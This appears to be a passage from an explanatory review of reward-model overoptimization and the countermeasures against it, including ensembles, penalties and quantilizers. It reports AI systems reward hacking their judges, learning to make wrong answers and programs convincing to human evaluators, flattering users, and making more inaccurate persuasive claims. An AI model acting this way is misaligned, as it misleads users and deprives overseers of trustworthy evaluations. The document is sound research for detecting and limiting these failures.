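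The same experiments show that results on a fixed test set can be misleading. A predictor trained on other models' responses ranked 76 percent of such responses correctly but only 59 percent of the generator's own. One trained on the generator's responses ranked 63 percent of other models' responses correctly and 66 percent of the generator's own. Razin and colleagues found that predictors of the first kind worked poorly for training generators and tended to cause reward hacking. However, Wen and colleagues found that testing predictors on the generator's own responses did not consistently improve forecasts of its quality after optimization.

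*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) tries to improve the measure by giving more weight to mistakes that would do more harm in training. This usually strengthens the measure's correlation with the final result, but it can still be weak.

### Judges that reason before they answer

The predictors in these experiments return a number, whereas a generative reward model is a language model that reads two responses and writes which is better, sometimes after reasoning. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied such judges on short stories in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. Their gold model had 32 billion parameters and learned from pairs of Reddit stories, with the story that got more votes treated as the better one. It agreed with the votes on 79 percent of new pairs. The researchers used its labels to train judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, some to answer at once and some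 to reason first.

The generator then wrote two stories for each prompt, the judge picked one, and training made the chosen story more likely relative to the other. The researchers rated successive versions of the generator on the Elo scale, which is used in chess, by how often the gold model preferred each version's stories.

At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on the fixed test set, but the judges that answered immediately trained the better generator in seven of eight matched comparisons. Their average advantage at the peak was 126 Elo points, or about two wins in every three comparisons. Within the training of a single reasoning judge, an intermediate version with 79.2 percent accuracy also trained a better generator than a later version with 82.3 percent.

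A judge's ratings of the generator it trains can be very misleading. In one run, the generator's rating from the reasoning judge used for training rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while its rating from the gold model fell from 803 to 501. On the Elo scale, that drop means the gold model would choose the later version's story over the earlier version's only about 15 percent of the time.

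Raychev and colleagues offer two possible reasons why a judge's accuracy on a fixed test set doesn't determine how it affects the generator. First, mistakes on different pairs change the generator's parameters in different directions and by different amounts, so two judges with the same error rate can have very different effects. Second, the training procedure shows each pair to the judge in both orders and discards the pair if the verdicts cancel out, so the generator learns from different pairs under different judges. They did not measure how much either effect contributed.

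The comparison also doesn't show that reasoning itself causes the problem, because the researchers trained the two kinds of judge by different methods. For five of the eight comparisons, the 95 percent interval for the peak advantage lay entirely above zero, but those intervals don't account for variation between repeated training runs.

Increasing the judge's size helped more predictably. For a generator with 4 billion parameters, the best judge had 14 billion and answered immediately, so a judge can usefully be larger than the generator it trains. The effect of the generator's size was less clear. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton compared generators of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that their gold scores peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. Under the reasoning judges, larger generators peaked earlier in training: the 8-billion-parameter generator at about step 130, the 4-billion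 one at about step 320, and the smaller ones near the end of the run. More capable generators may find a judge's weaknesses faster, but the two studies measure optimization differently and neither tested many sizes.

### The gold model's own errors

In all these experiments the gold model plays the human, and the researchers treat its verdict as the truth. The gold score therefore takes the place of both the human verdict and true quality, which makes evaluator error zero by definition. What remains is

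predicted verdict = gold score + predictor error

The curves can measure only predictor error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton name this as the main limitation of their work. They point out that labelers may choose outputs that only appear to match what they want, and that the experiments don't capture the overoptimization this causes.

A gold model trained on human preferences also learns some of people's mistakes. If it were trained on city councillors' preferences, it would give the plan with the fragile timetable a high score, and the researchers would record the spread of fragile timetables as an improvement. The gold score can therefore rise while evaluator error also rises, and a developer who stopped optimizing when the gold score peaked could still deliver designs that exploit people's mistakes.

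Gold models also make mistakes that people wouldn't. The 2022 paper lists the answers that best-of-n selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 candidates, the predictor's top choice was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100, it was a description of a tornado, which scored −0.34. With 30,000, it was a sentence about potholes, which scored 0.55. The experiment therefore counts the potholes as the best of the three answers, although anyone who knows the riddle would pick the sponge.

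In one story-writing setting, where the judge and generator each had 4 billion parameters, 94 percent of the stories from the generator's highest-rated version opened with the same line. The gold model, which compares two stories at a time, still rated that version highly. Raychev and colleagues also showed a different language model 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of training. It chose the story from the generator trained with quick judges in 42 pairs, which is close to half, so the advantage in the main experiment may depend on which gold model was used.

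A further problem is that the gold model, judges and generators in that study all came from the Qwen3 family, and those in the 2022 experiments all came from the GPT-3 series. Models with a common origin may share preferences that people lack. If so, a predictor would match its gold model more closely than it matches people, and the curves would make optimization look safer than it is.

Some tasks allow researchers to measure results without relying on a model's predictions. *CriticHack* (2026) trained simulated robots against learned visual rewards and used the simulator's state to check what the robots had done. Their success rate rose, but one kind of failure also became more common, which a researcher looking only for a decline in overall success would have missed. However, the simulator's state doesn't include human judgments, and measuring evaluator error requires both human judgments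 and an independent measure of quality for the same outputs.

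## Tests with real people

Many studies with real people collect only human verdicts, or close substitutes such as clicks, and have no independent measure of quality. They can show transfer, meaning that outputs optimized against a predictor also gain more approval from real people, but they can't show harm, meaning that people end up with worse outputs or accept more bad ones than before.

### Wrong answers that people approve

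In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues measured both, using tasks with known answers. In one task, a language model with 7 billion parameters received a question about a long passage, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of the same size wrote a program for a competition problem, and an average of 34 tests per problem determined whether the program was correct.

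They trained the question-answering model separately against two predictors. One was trained on human judgments of arguments about the same kind of question, and the other on 38,716 comparisons by users of Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare chatbots' answers. For programming, the team had too few human judgments to train a predictor, so they used a hand-written rule instead. Because people in a pilot study mostly checked a program with two or three simple tests, the rule rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. It correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, compared with 0.63 between different people's verdicts and 0.49 between true correctness and human verdicts.

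The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 engineering and computer science students, who had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. For each task, they judged outputs on 250 problems. They did not know whether an output came from before or after training, and they earned more money for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
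|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, predictor trained on similar questions | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, predictor trained on Chatbot Arena | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The last column covers only problems that both versions got wrong, so it shows that wrong outputs had become more convincing. In the first row, evaluators were wrong 58.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. Lack of effort doesn't explain this. Readers used their full three minutes with both versions, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

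Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence was more believable. Its incorrect programs also became harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8 percent of the official ones. The original model's program passed 58.3 percent of the official tests, but its clearer structure let the evaluator find the error.

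As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness and had people judge 160 of the problems. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and false approvals increased much less than in the main experiment. Reinforcement learning alone therefore doesn't make wrong outputs so convincing, and the effect depends on which outputs are rewarded. The comparison is weaker evidence for the questions, because rewarding only the right answer does nothing to improve the argument. Evaluators found many of the control model's arguments unconvincing and marked themselves unsure.

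### The missing passage

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) describe serious problems they found in the experiment's code while trying to build on it. During training, neither predictor received the passage the question was about. A predictor that has only a question, two answers and an argument can't check the argument against the text, so it can only reward arguments that sound right.

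The code cut the passages given to the question-answering model from an average of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) to 482. Chandna and colleagues had another language model check the shortened passages, and it judged that 86 to 88 percent lacked enough information to answer the questions. The question-answering model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to persuade. When they reran the original training, the model ended up giving a single letter, either A or B, about 98 percent of the time.

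They then repeated the training against the Chatbot Arena predictor with the full passages, a newer model that could read them, and an instruction to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, and the predicted verdict also rose. When they kept the newer model but withheld the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall as it had in their rerun of the original. The full passages therefore explain most of the gain in accuracy, but it is less clear which change stopped the decline.

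*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They said that shortened inputs are common in training software, and that they had withheld the passage from the predictor on purpose because real evaluators have no time to check every answer against a long document. The critics object that the original paper mentions neither choice and presents its setup as standard practice.

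The critics are right on that point. The experiment shows what can happen when a predictor has no way to tell right answers from wrong ones, a situation most developers would try to avoid when training a chatbot. But the criticism weakens the evidence for transfer less, because the human evaluators did have the passage in front of them and still approved more wrong answers after training. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluations, so we don't know whether the corrected model's remaining errors, on 28 percent of questions, are more convincing than the errors it made before.

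The flawed setup may also resemble design work more closely than the corrected one does. Neither the predictor that scores a transit plan nor the evaluators whose verdicts it learned from can check the plan against running trains, and a longer input would not fix that.

The programming result has held up better. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem statements and limited each program to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But Chandna and colleagues wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

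### Choosing the most persuasive reply

A much larger experiment used a predictor trained on people's actual changes of opinion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies with a total of 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Most talked with a language model instructed to argue for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

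The researchers trained the predictor, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 56,283 of these conversations. At each turn, the generator wrote 12 candidate replies in one study and 20 in another, and the participant received the one the predictor rated most persuasive (best-of-n selection). Choosing among 12 replies adds at most 1.57 nats of KL divergence, so the seven choices in an average conversation add up to about 11 nats. Reaching the same divergence by choosing once among whole conversations would take about 160,000 candidates.

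With two open models from Meta's Llama family, selection made the conversations 2.32 points more persuasive. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, shifted opinions by about 9 points instead of 6, which matched a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. Selection also lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points, which means about one more inaccurate claim in every seven or eight conversations with six checkable claims each. A language model with web search rated each claim, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

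The team also trained the same models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. This had no clear effect on persuasion (+0.26 points) but raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 points, so training on persuasive material doesn't always reduce accuracy.

Hackenburg and colleagues think information is the main reason some models persuade better than others, because the most persuasive ones made many checkable claims. Selection added 1.15 claims per conversation. Across the prompts they tried, each additional claim was associated with a 0.30-point increase in persuasion. At that rate, the extra claims would explain only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points, so the predictor probably relied on other features as well.

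The researchers concluded that inaccuracy was more likely a by-product of persuasiveness than a cause of it. When they told the larger Llama model to use made-up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.51 points, but its persuasiveness didn't increase (it fell by 0.73 points, within the range of chance). Across all the conditions, more inaccurate claims also weren't associated with more persuasion after accounting for the total number of claims. If they're right, inaccuracy increased without itself being rewarded, like the tight timetables that accompanied clear maps in the earlier example, though participants received less accurate information either way.

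Selection did much less for models that companies had already trained extensively, with no effect in one study (−0.08 points) and a small effect in the other (+0.80), for a weighted average of 0.63. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' replies are more alike, which leaves the predictor less to choose from. This fits the limit derived by Aouad and colleagues, in which the possible gain from selection is proportional to the spread among candidates. Hackenburg and colleagues also say their estimate is probably a lower bound, because the predictor never chose between replies written under different prompts.

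Information about the individual participant made little difference. Giving the system a person's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions their age, education and politics, added 0.43 points on average and never more than one point. If a predictor has learned what persuades people in general, a generator may therefore lose little persuasive power by not knowing who will read its plans. However, the generators in these experiments had all trained on huge amounts of human writing.

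In a follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. If city councillors judge written cases in the same way, false claims will hardly lower their verdicts, and a predictor fitted to those verdicts will hardly penalize false claims either. The study used instructions instead of a trained predictor to make models persuasive, so its results don't measure the effect of optimization.

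Most of the persuasion wore off. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the follow-up, the AI systems' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. This fading is reassuring about political opinions but less so about designs, because a council that approves a transit plan may sign contracts before its enthusiasm fades.

These experiments give good evidence of transfer, but the researchers asked for persuasion and trained the predictor to recognize it, whereas the developers of a transit generator want good plans and would get persuasion as a side effect. The experiments also have no measure of true quality apart from the accuracy of the claims, because there is no correct answer to compare a political opinion against.

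### Clicks, hearts and longer conversations

The follow-up's last study measured behavior as well, since people may change their survey answers without changing what they do. Participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity, and those who had talked with an AI system donated a share 14.7 percentage points larger than those who had talked with professional fundraisers. Companies have run larger tests of behavior on their own users, with trained predictors.

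Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) tested AdLlama, Meta's model for rewriting advertisements, in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*. They built its predictor from past advertisements that differed only in wording, treating the version with the higher click rate as preferred in a Bradley–Terry comparison. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter generator on the predictor's scores, with a penalty for KL divergence. They also penalized length because the model tended to write advertisements that were too long.

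For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or a model that had only learned to imitate good examples. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7 percent higher click rate, or roughly 3.3 clicks per hundred views instead of 3.1. The p-value was 0.03, and the reported standard error gives a 95 percent interval from just under 1 percent to about 13 percent. It is therefore fairly certain that AdLlama raised the click rate, but uncertain by how much.

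The predictor had learned only from past clicks, and new users clicked more on the text it scored highly, so its predictions carried over to real behavior. Advertisers could edit or ignore the suggestions, and those with AdLlama created 18.5 percent more variations of their advertisements. The extra variations may explain part of the increase in clicks. Facebook's delivery system shows the best-performing variations more often, so having more of them could raise the click rate even if the average text were no better.

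Nobody measured whether the people who clicked were glad they had, so the experiment doesn't show harm. Jiang and colleagues describe clicks as a stand-in for purchases, which are too rare to give a clear signal. A higher click rate could come from text that explains a useful product more clearly, which would also raise purchases, or from text that overpromises and disappoints the people who click.

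The same limitation applies to an earlier test on an entertainment chatbot app. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained predictors on signs of engagement, such as whether the user replied again, and used them to pick the best of several candidate replies. In randomized tests, conversations became up to 70 percent longer, and the number of users who came back rose by more than 30 percent. The gains grew slowly with more training data, by about 11 percentage points for each tenfold increase. Irvine and colleagues take a longer conversation as a sign that the user is enjoying it, but they didn't ask users, and it could also mean that the user finds it hard to stop.

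Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, came closer to measuring a downside. Users of Meta's AI chatbot can add a heart to a reply, and the team trained a predictor on a million examples to estimate a reply's chance of getting one. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them trained for hearts, the predictor's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. The team then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model, giving the heart predictor no weight, a small weight or a larger one alongside predictors of helpfulness and safety. In live use, the small weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7 percent and the larger one by 28 percent. Users give a heart to only about one reply in a thousand, so the larger rise means roughly three more hearts per 10,000 replies.

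As hearts increased, the scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and helpfulness fell further under the larger weight. Those scores come from predictors trained on expert annotators' judgments, so they aren't an independent measure of quality, but they do show that users' preferences had begun to diverge from the experts'. One reason is that users seldom give a heart to a refusal, even a justified one, so the heart predictor gave some justified refusals low scores.

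With too much weight on hearts, the model also began to end its replies with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often give a heart to close a conversation warmly, so a farewell could prompt one without making the answer better. That would make the farewell an evaluator-exploiting feature, which the model could acquire without representing why people send hearts. But Han and colleagues don't report testing the farewells separately, and some users may have liked them.

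### Flattery

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues analysed comparisons that Anthropic had collected from people and found that evaluators were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's beliefs. They then used best-of-n selection against the preference model behind Claude 2, one of Anthropic's chatbots. As n increased, some forms of sycophancy became more common and others less. But the preference model selected more sycophantic answers than it did with an added request for truthful ones. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarizes the outcome as optimization that sometimes sacrificed truthfulness for agreement.

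Sharma and colleagues also found that people sometimes prefer a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. But Wen and colleagues point out that the answers in that human study came from a model explicitly told to deceive. The study shows that people are vulnerable to flattery and that a preference model can select for it, but it didn't have human evaluators judge the answers the preference model selected.

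In April 2025, OpenAI unintentionally tested on ChatGPT's users what happens when a model is optimized for human approval. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Before the launch, OpenAI's automatic evaluations had generally looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the model, but some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive response from users, completed the rollout on April 25, and began withdrawing it three days later.

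As with the perfect predictor in the earlier example, the evaluators' verdicts didn't reveal the fault. Asking users whether they like a model can't reveal that it is too likable. The people who warned about it were judging the model by a different standard.

The account is limited as evidence because OpenAI reports no figures or control group, and it had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first statement, which Willison (2025) quoted on his blog, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Both explanations are plausible, but neither establishes how much the thumbs-up signal contributed.

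In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran two controlled experiments with 1,604 participants on advice about personal conflicts. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Those who received sycophantic advice became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the advice higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

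A predictor trained on those ratings would favor the advice that made people less willing to make peace. But the researchers controlled how sycophantic the advice was and didn't produce it by optimizing against a predictor. Whether the advice was bad also depends on the case, because some people in a conflict are in the right.

### Images optimized on vision models

The text generators in these studies had all learned from human writing, so some of their persuasive power may have come from that and not from the predictor. Two studies of images avoid this problem, because their only source of information about people was a network trained to name the objects in photographs. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues slightly altered photographs to make such networks misclassify them, and found that the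 changes also biased people's choices in the same direction. In *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs* (2023), Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo found that small changes computed from ordinary networks had little effect on what people reported seeing, but that changes of the same size had a strong effect when computed from networks trained to resist such manipulation. These changes could even steer people toward an object the researchers had chosen. Changes that people ignore have less effect on resistant networks, so optimizing against these networks finds more of the changes that people respond to. This is what one would expect if a better predictor passes on more of people's own errors. However, naming an object is a much simpler judgment than approving a transit plan, and none of these networks had learned from anyone's approval.

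### Transfer and harm compared

Tests with real people, and not just theory or simulated users, now provide strong evidence that optimizing against a predictor can find features that work on people. Separate teams have found this transfer in randomized experiments, using both selection and training, and have measured it in people's opinions, clicks and hearts. The effects are mostly modest, and in the persuasion studies they were close to zero for the most capable models. The typical effect may be smaller than the published ones, because companies have more reason to publish a successful test than a failed one.

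The evidence for harm is weaker, partly because few researchers have looked for it. Only two studies, one by Wen and colleagues and the 2025 persuasion experiments, combined a trained predictor, real people and an independent check on the same outputs. In the study by Wen and colleagues, false approvals increased most after training in which the predictor couldn't check the answers. In the persuasion experiments, accuracy fell by about two points. The company tests included no measurement that could have shown that users were worse off.

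Most of these studies also compare only two or three levels of optimization, rather than tracing a whole curve as the experiments with gold models do, so they can't show at what point human approval and true quality begin to diverge, or whether they diverge at all in a well-built system. Repeating the question-answering experiment with the full passages, and with human evaluations at several stages of training, would show whether the two diverge for at least one task.

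## Countermeasures and which error each one reduces

Most published countermeasures make the approval predictor match human judgments more closely. This can stop a generator from scoring well with a repetitive plan that councillors would reject. But if councillors admire a fragile timetable, an accurate predictor will also score it highly, so developers have to optimize less hard or obtain better judgments of quality.

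| Countermeasure | Effect on predictor error | Effect on evaluator error | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of predictors | Reduces the part that members don't share | None, or a slight increase | Training and running several models |
| Fresh human comparisons | Reduces it where the generator now operates | Teaches it to the predictor more exactly | New labels every round |
| Tuned selection, early stopping | Limits it | Limits it only if developers measure true quality | Designs with independent scores |
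| KL or chi-squared penalty | Limits it | Limits it | Lost quality |
| Filter or quantilizer | Limits it by a known factor | Limits it by the same factor | Lost quality |
| Better-informed evaluators | None, or an increase if labels become scarcer | Reduces it | Time and expertise per label |
| Outcomes or known answers in the reward | Reduces it | Reduces it | Works only where someone can measure quality |

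### Combining several predictors

Developers can train several predictors and combine their scores, so that a design has to do well with more than one of them. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* compares three ways of combining them: taking the average, taking the lowest score, and subtracting a penalty for disagreement,

score = average − λ × variance

Suppose five predictors each give a sound plan 2 points. Four of them give a repetitive plan 1 point, but the fifth gives it 8. The repetitive plan wins on the average, 2.4 to 2. The sound plan wins on the lowest score, 2 to 1, and on the penalized average with λ at 0.5, 2 to −1.5. But if all five predictors give the fragile plan 3 points, it wins under every rule.

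The experiments used five predictors that differed only in their random seeds, with a gold model in place of people. In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 candidates, the two cautious rules showed no overoptimization. When a quarter of the labels were wrong, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 75 percent over single predictors, though simple averaging still overoptimized. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules needed a small KL penalty to prevent overoptimization completely. A single predictor needed a penalty 20 times as large, which significantly reduced performance.

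Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using human annotators' preferences. For each task and model size, they trained 25 predictors by fine-tuning five separately pretrained language models five times each. The 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons, but two predictors with different pretraining ranked different candidates first out of 16 more than half the time.

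Ensembles were more useful when their members had different pretraining. In best-of-n selection, summaries chosen by these ensembles beat the unoptimized model's 90 percent of the time, compared with 87.3 percent for ensembles that shared pretraining and 85.3 percent for single predictors. A larger model trained on the same preferences judged the summaries, so it may have shared some of the predictors' errors. Reinforcement learning showed more reward hacking when the judge was not trained on those preferences.

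All the predictors in an ensemble shared some errors. Reinforcement learning against an ensemble raised the share of chatbot answers containing lists to roughly 50 percent, though only about 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data had them. Summaries doubled in length, although annotators had preferred only slightly longer ones. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimization moves outputs far from the training data, where all the predictors extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Errors of this kind can't be detected by measuring how much the predictors disagree.

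In the earlier worked example, the predictor error has a variance of 0.64. If half of that variance is shared by all members of the ensemble and the other half is independent, averaging five predictors leaves the shared part at 0.32 and reduces the independent part to 0.064. For a design that scores 2.5 standard deviations above average, expected quality rises from 1.82 points to 1.96, and expected predictor error falls from 1.16 to 0.75. Expected evaluator error rises slightly, from 0.45 to 0.49. Adding more predictors cannot remove the shared part, and it cannot remove the evaluators' errors either, because all the predictors are trained on the same verdicts.

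Ensembles don't have to use much compute. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), a single model with three small scoring layers achieved gold scores similar to those of three separate models. But members that share most of their parameters are likely to make the same errors. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles with separately trained add-ons inside the network resisted reward hacking better than ensembles with only separate scoring layers.

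### Asking people again

Developers can also collect comparisons of the optimized generator's designs and retrain the predictor on them. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated four rounds of this, using a gold model in place of human judges. In each round, the latest generator answered 1,000 instructions twice, and the gold model chose the better answer in each pair. They then trained a new predictor on these choices and optimized a generator against it.

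With the first predictor, the gold score became negative beyond about 200 nats of KL divergence, but by the fourth round it stayed positive in that range. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth in every variant the researchers used.

Keeping the comparisons from every round worked better than using only the latest ones. Restarting from the original generator each round also helped. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the previous round's generator, it often failed to recover from earlier overoptimization because its outputs had lost much of their variety.

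In this simulation, any closer match to the gold model counts as progress. But if human evaluators still have only an afternoon to judge the designs, new comparisons would correct the predictor's tendency to overrate repetition while reinforcing its tendency to overrate fragile timetables.

From fresh comparisons, the predictor may learn the evaluators' error more exactly. When one plan in 10,000 has a fragile timetable, only about one comparison in 5,000 is between a plan with a fragile timetable and one without, so the predictor has little evidence of how much evaluators like fragile timetables. After the training run raised the share of such plans to 69 percent, about 430 of every 1,000 fresh comparisons are of this kind. If the evaluators have three hours this time, or a tool that simulates a late departure, the predictor can learn from those same 430 comparisons to score fragile timetables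 lower.

### Choosing where to stop

Another option is to keep the predictor and limit how strongly its scores influence the result. Khalaf and colleagues developed HedgeTune, which estimates the best number of candidates to choose from, using designs that have both a predicted score and a measure of true quality. It converts each predicted score to a percentile and finds the point where one more candidate would no longer raise expected quality.

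In their earlier example, where average quality is proportional to u^12 × (1 − u) at percentile u, the winner's expected quality is proportional to

n / ((n + 12)(n + 13))

This is largest when n² = 156, or n ≈ 12.5, which is why 12 or 13 candidates worked best.

HedgeTune can also tune soft best-of-n, which draws n candidates and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(λ × score). At λ = 0 every candidate is equally likely, and at very high λ the method almost always picks the highest-scoring one. In one test, the predictor was exact except among the top 5 percent of responses, where higher scores meant lower quality. With about 50 or more candidates, tuned soft best-of-n gave about 10 percent more true reward than best-of-n.

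In early stopping, developers save versions of the generator during training and keep the one that does best on a measure other than the predictor's score.

The choice of measure determines which error these methods control. If developers use human verdicts, they will stop when the predictor begins to disagree with people, but not when people begin to misjudge the designs. In the earlier example where polish came at the expense of substance, human verdicts kept rising as quality fell, so calibrating on them would lead to more optimization. Calibrating on simulated train services would lead to none. Wahi similarly notes that testing on new cases scored by the same judge can reveal that a system has memorized old cases, but can miss a shortcut that works on that judge in every case.

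### Penalties that limit amplification

A penalty on divergence doesn't require anyone to know where the errors are. Wahi uses a standard inequality to show what a limit on KL divergence guarantees. If a design's error always lies within a range of M points, optimization can raise the average error by at most

M × √(KL/2)

With a range of 4 points, the limit is 0.4 points at a divergence of 0.02 nats. At 2 nats, it equals the full range and excludes nothing. The limit applies to evaluator error as well as predictor error. It also applies to true quality, so a limit tight enough to rule out large harm also rules out large improvement.

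The usual KL penalty has a further weakness, since it lets a feature's frequency grow exponentially with its score. A chi-squared penalty makes that growth linear. It charges for the average squared change in probability, so a design that becomes 100 times as common adds far more to the cost than under KL. As long as no design's probability reaches zero, the best generator multiplies each design's probability by

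1 + (score − average score) / β

In the earlier example, a fragile timetable appears in one plan in 10,000, and plans with it score one point above all others. With a chi-squared penalty and a β of 0.1, its frequency rises by a factor of about 11, to 11 plans in 10,000. With a KL penalty and the same β, 69 percent of plans had it. The two penalties use different units, so equal values of β don't mean equal strictness. But halving β to 0.05 raises the chi-squared factor only to about 21, whereas under KL it raised the factor on the odds from 22,000 to 485 million.

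*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) applies this penalty during training. Huang and colleagues apply it to selection and call the method inference-time pessimism. It works because the average error after optimization is at most

√(average squared factor) × √(average squared error)

where both averages are over the original generator's designs. If the predictor's typical error is 0.1 points and the penalty holds the average squared factor to 4, the average error cannot exceed 0.2 points. KL divergence gives no such protection. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, a change that cost only 0.013 nats would raise the average squared factor to about 1,000.

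The error in this formula depends on the standard the developers used to measure it. If they compared the predictor's scores with human verdicts, the guarantee covers only predictor error. The penalty still limits features that exploit evaluators, but the developers don't know by how much.

A developer draws candidates one at a time and accepts each with a probability proportional to its factor. Drawing more candidates than needed doesn't weaken the guarantee. The team compared the method with best-of-8,192 on school mathematics problems. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6 percent relative to the unoptimized model, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9 percent. With the strongest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy slightly more than the pessimistic method did, by 13.1 percent compared with 12.4. Many of the differences across tasks could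 have been due to chance. The team also reported results for the best value of β, which a developer could identify only with some measure of true quality.

### Using the predictor as a filter

A developer can instead use the predictor only to reject poor designs. A filter passes the share q of the generator's proposals that score highest, and the developer picks one of those at random. If a plan fails, its probability becomes zero. If it passes, its probability is divided by q, because the passing plans had a total probability of q and now have a total of 1. Therefore

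new probability ≤ original probability / q

Adding this up over all plans with a given feature shows that the filter can make that feature at most 1/q times as common. With q at 0.5, a feature that appears in one proposal in 10,000 can appear in at most one delivered plan in 5,000. This holds for any predictor, even one that gives the feature an infinite score, and no matter how much evaluators like the feature.

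Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed this rule as a general design for AI systems and called it a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives the example of a system that maximizes its stock market winnings without regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer would pick at random from the top share q of some trusted set of strategies. Its expected harm is at most 1/q times the average harm of strategies in that set. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives an exact version for cases where several options tie at the threshold, which divides the remaining probability among them in proportion to their original probabilities.

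*When to use quantilization* explains that no rule with the same cap on amplification achieves a higher average score than quantilization. If no plan may become more than t times as likely, the average is highest when each of the top 1/t of plans becomes exactly t times as likely, which uses all the available probability. Best-of-16 and a filter that passes the top 1/16 of plans both have a cap of 16. With normally distributed scores, the filter's choice averages 1.97 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.77 for best-of-16.

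The cost is lost quality. The next table uses the worked example with independent normal errors, and assumes that the feature always passes.

| Share passed, q | Frequency of a 1-in-10,000 feature | Expected gain in true quality (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 5,000 | 0.58 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.28 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 100 | 1.94 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 10 | 2.45 |

The best of 1,000 candidates gained 2.36 points in this example, so passing half of all plans gives up about three quarters of the possible improvement. In return, the chance of delivering the fragile plan falls from 9.5 percent to 0.02 percent. The filter is the better choice if a fragile plan is more than about 19 points worse than the plan the city would otherwise have received. A design that endangers passengers could easily be that much worse, but an advertisement with an exaggerated headline is unlikely to be.

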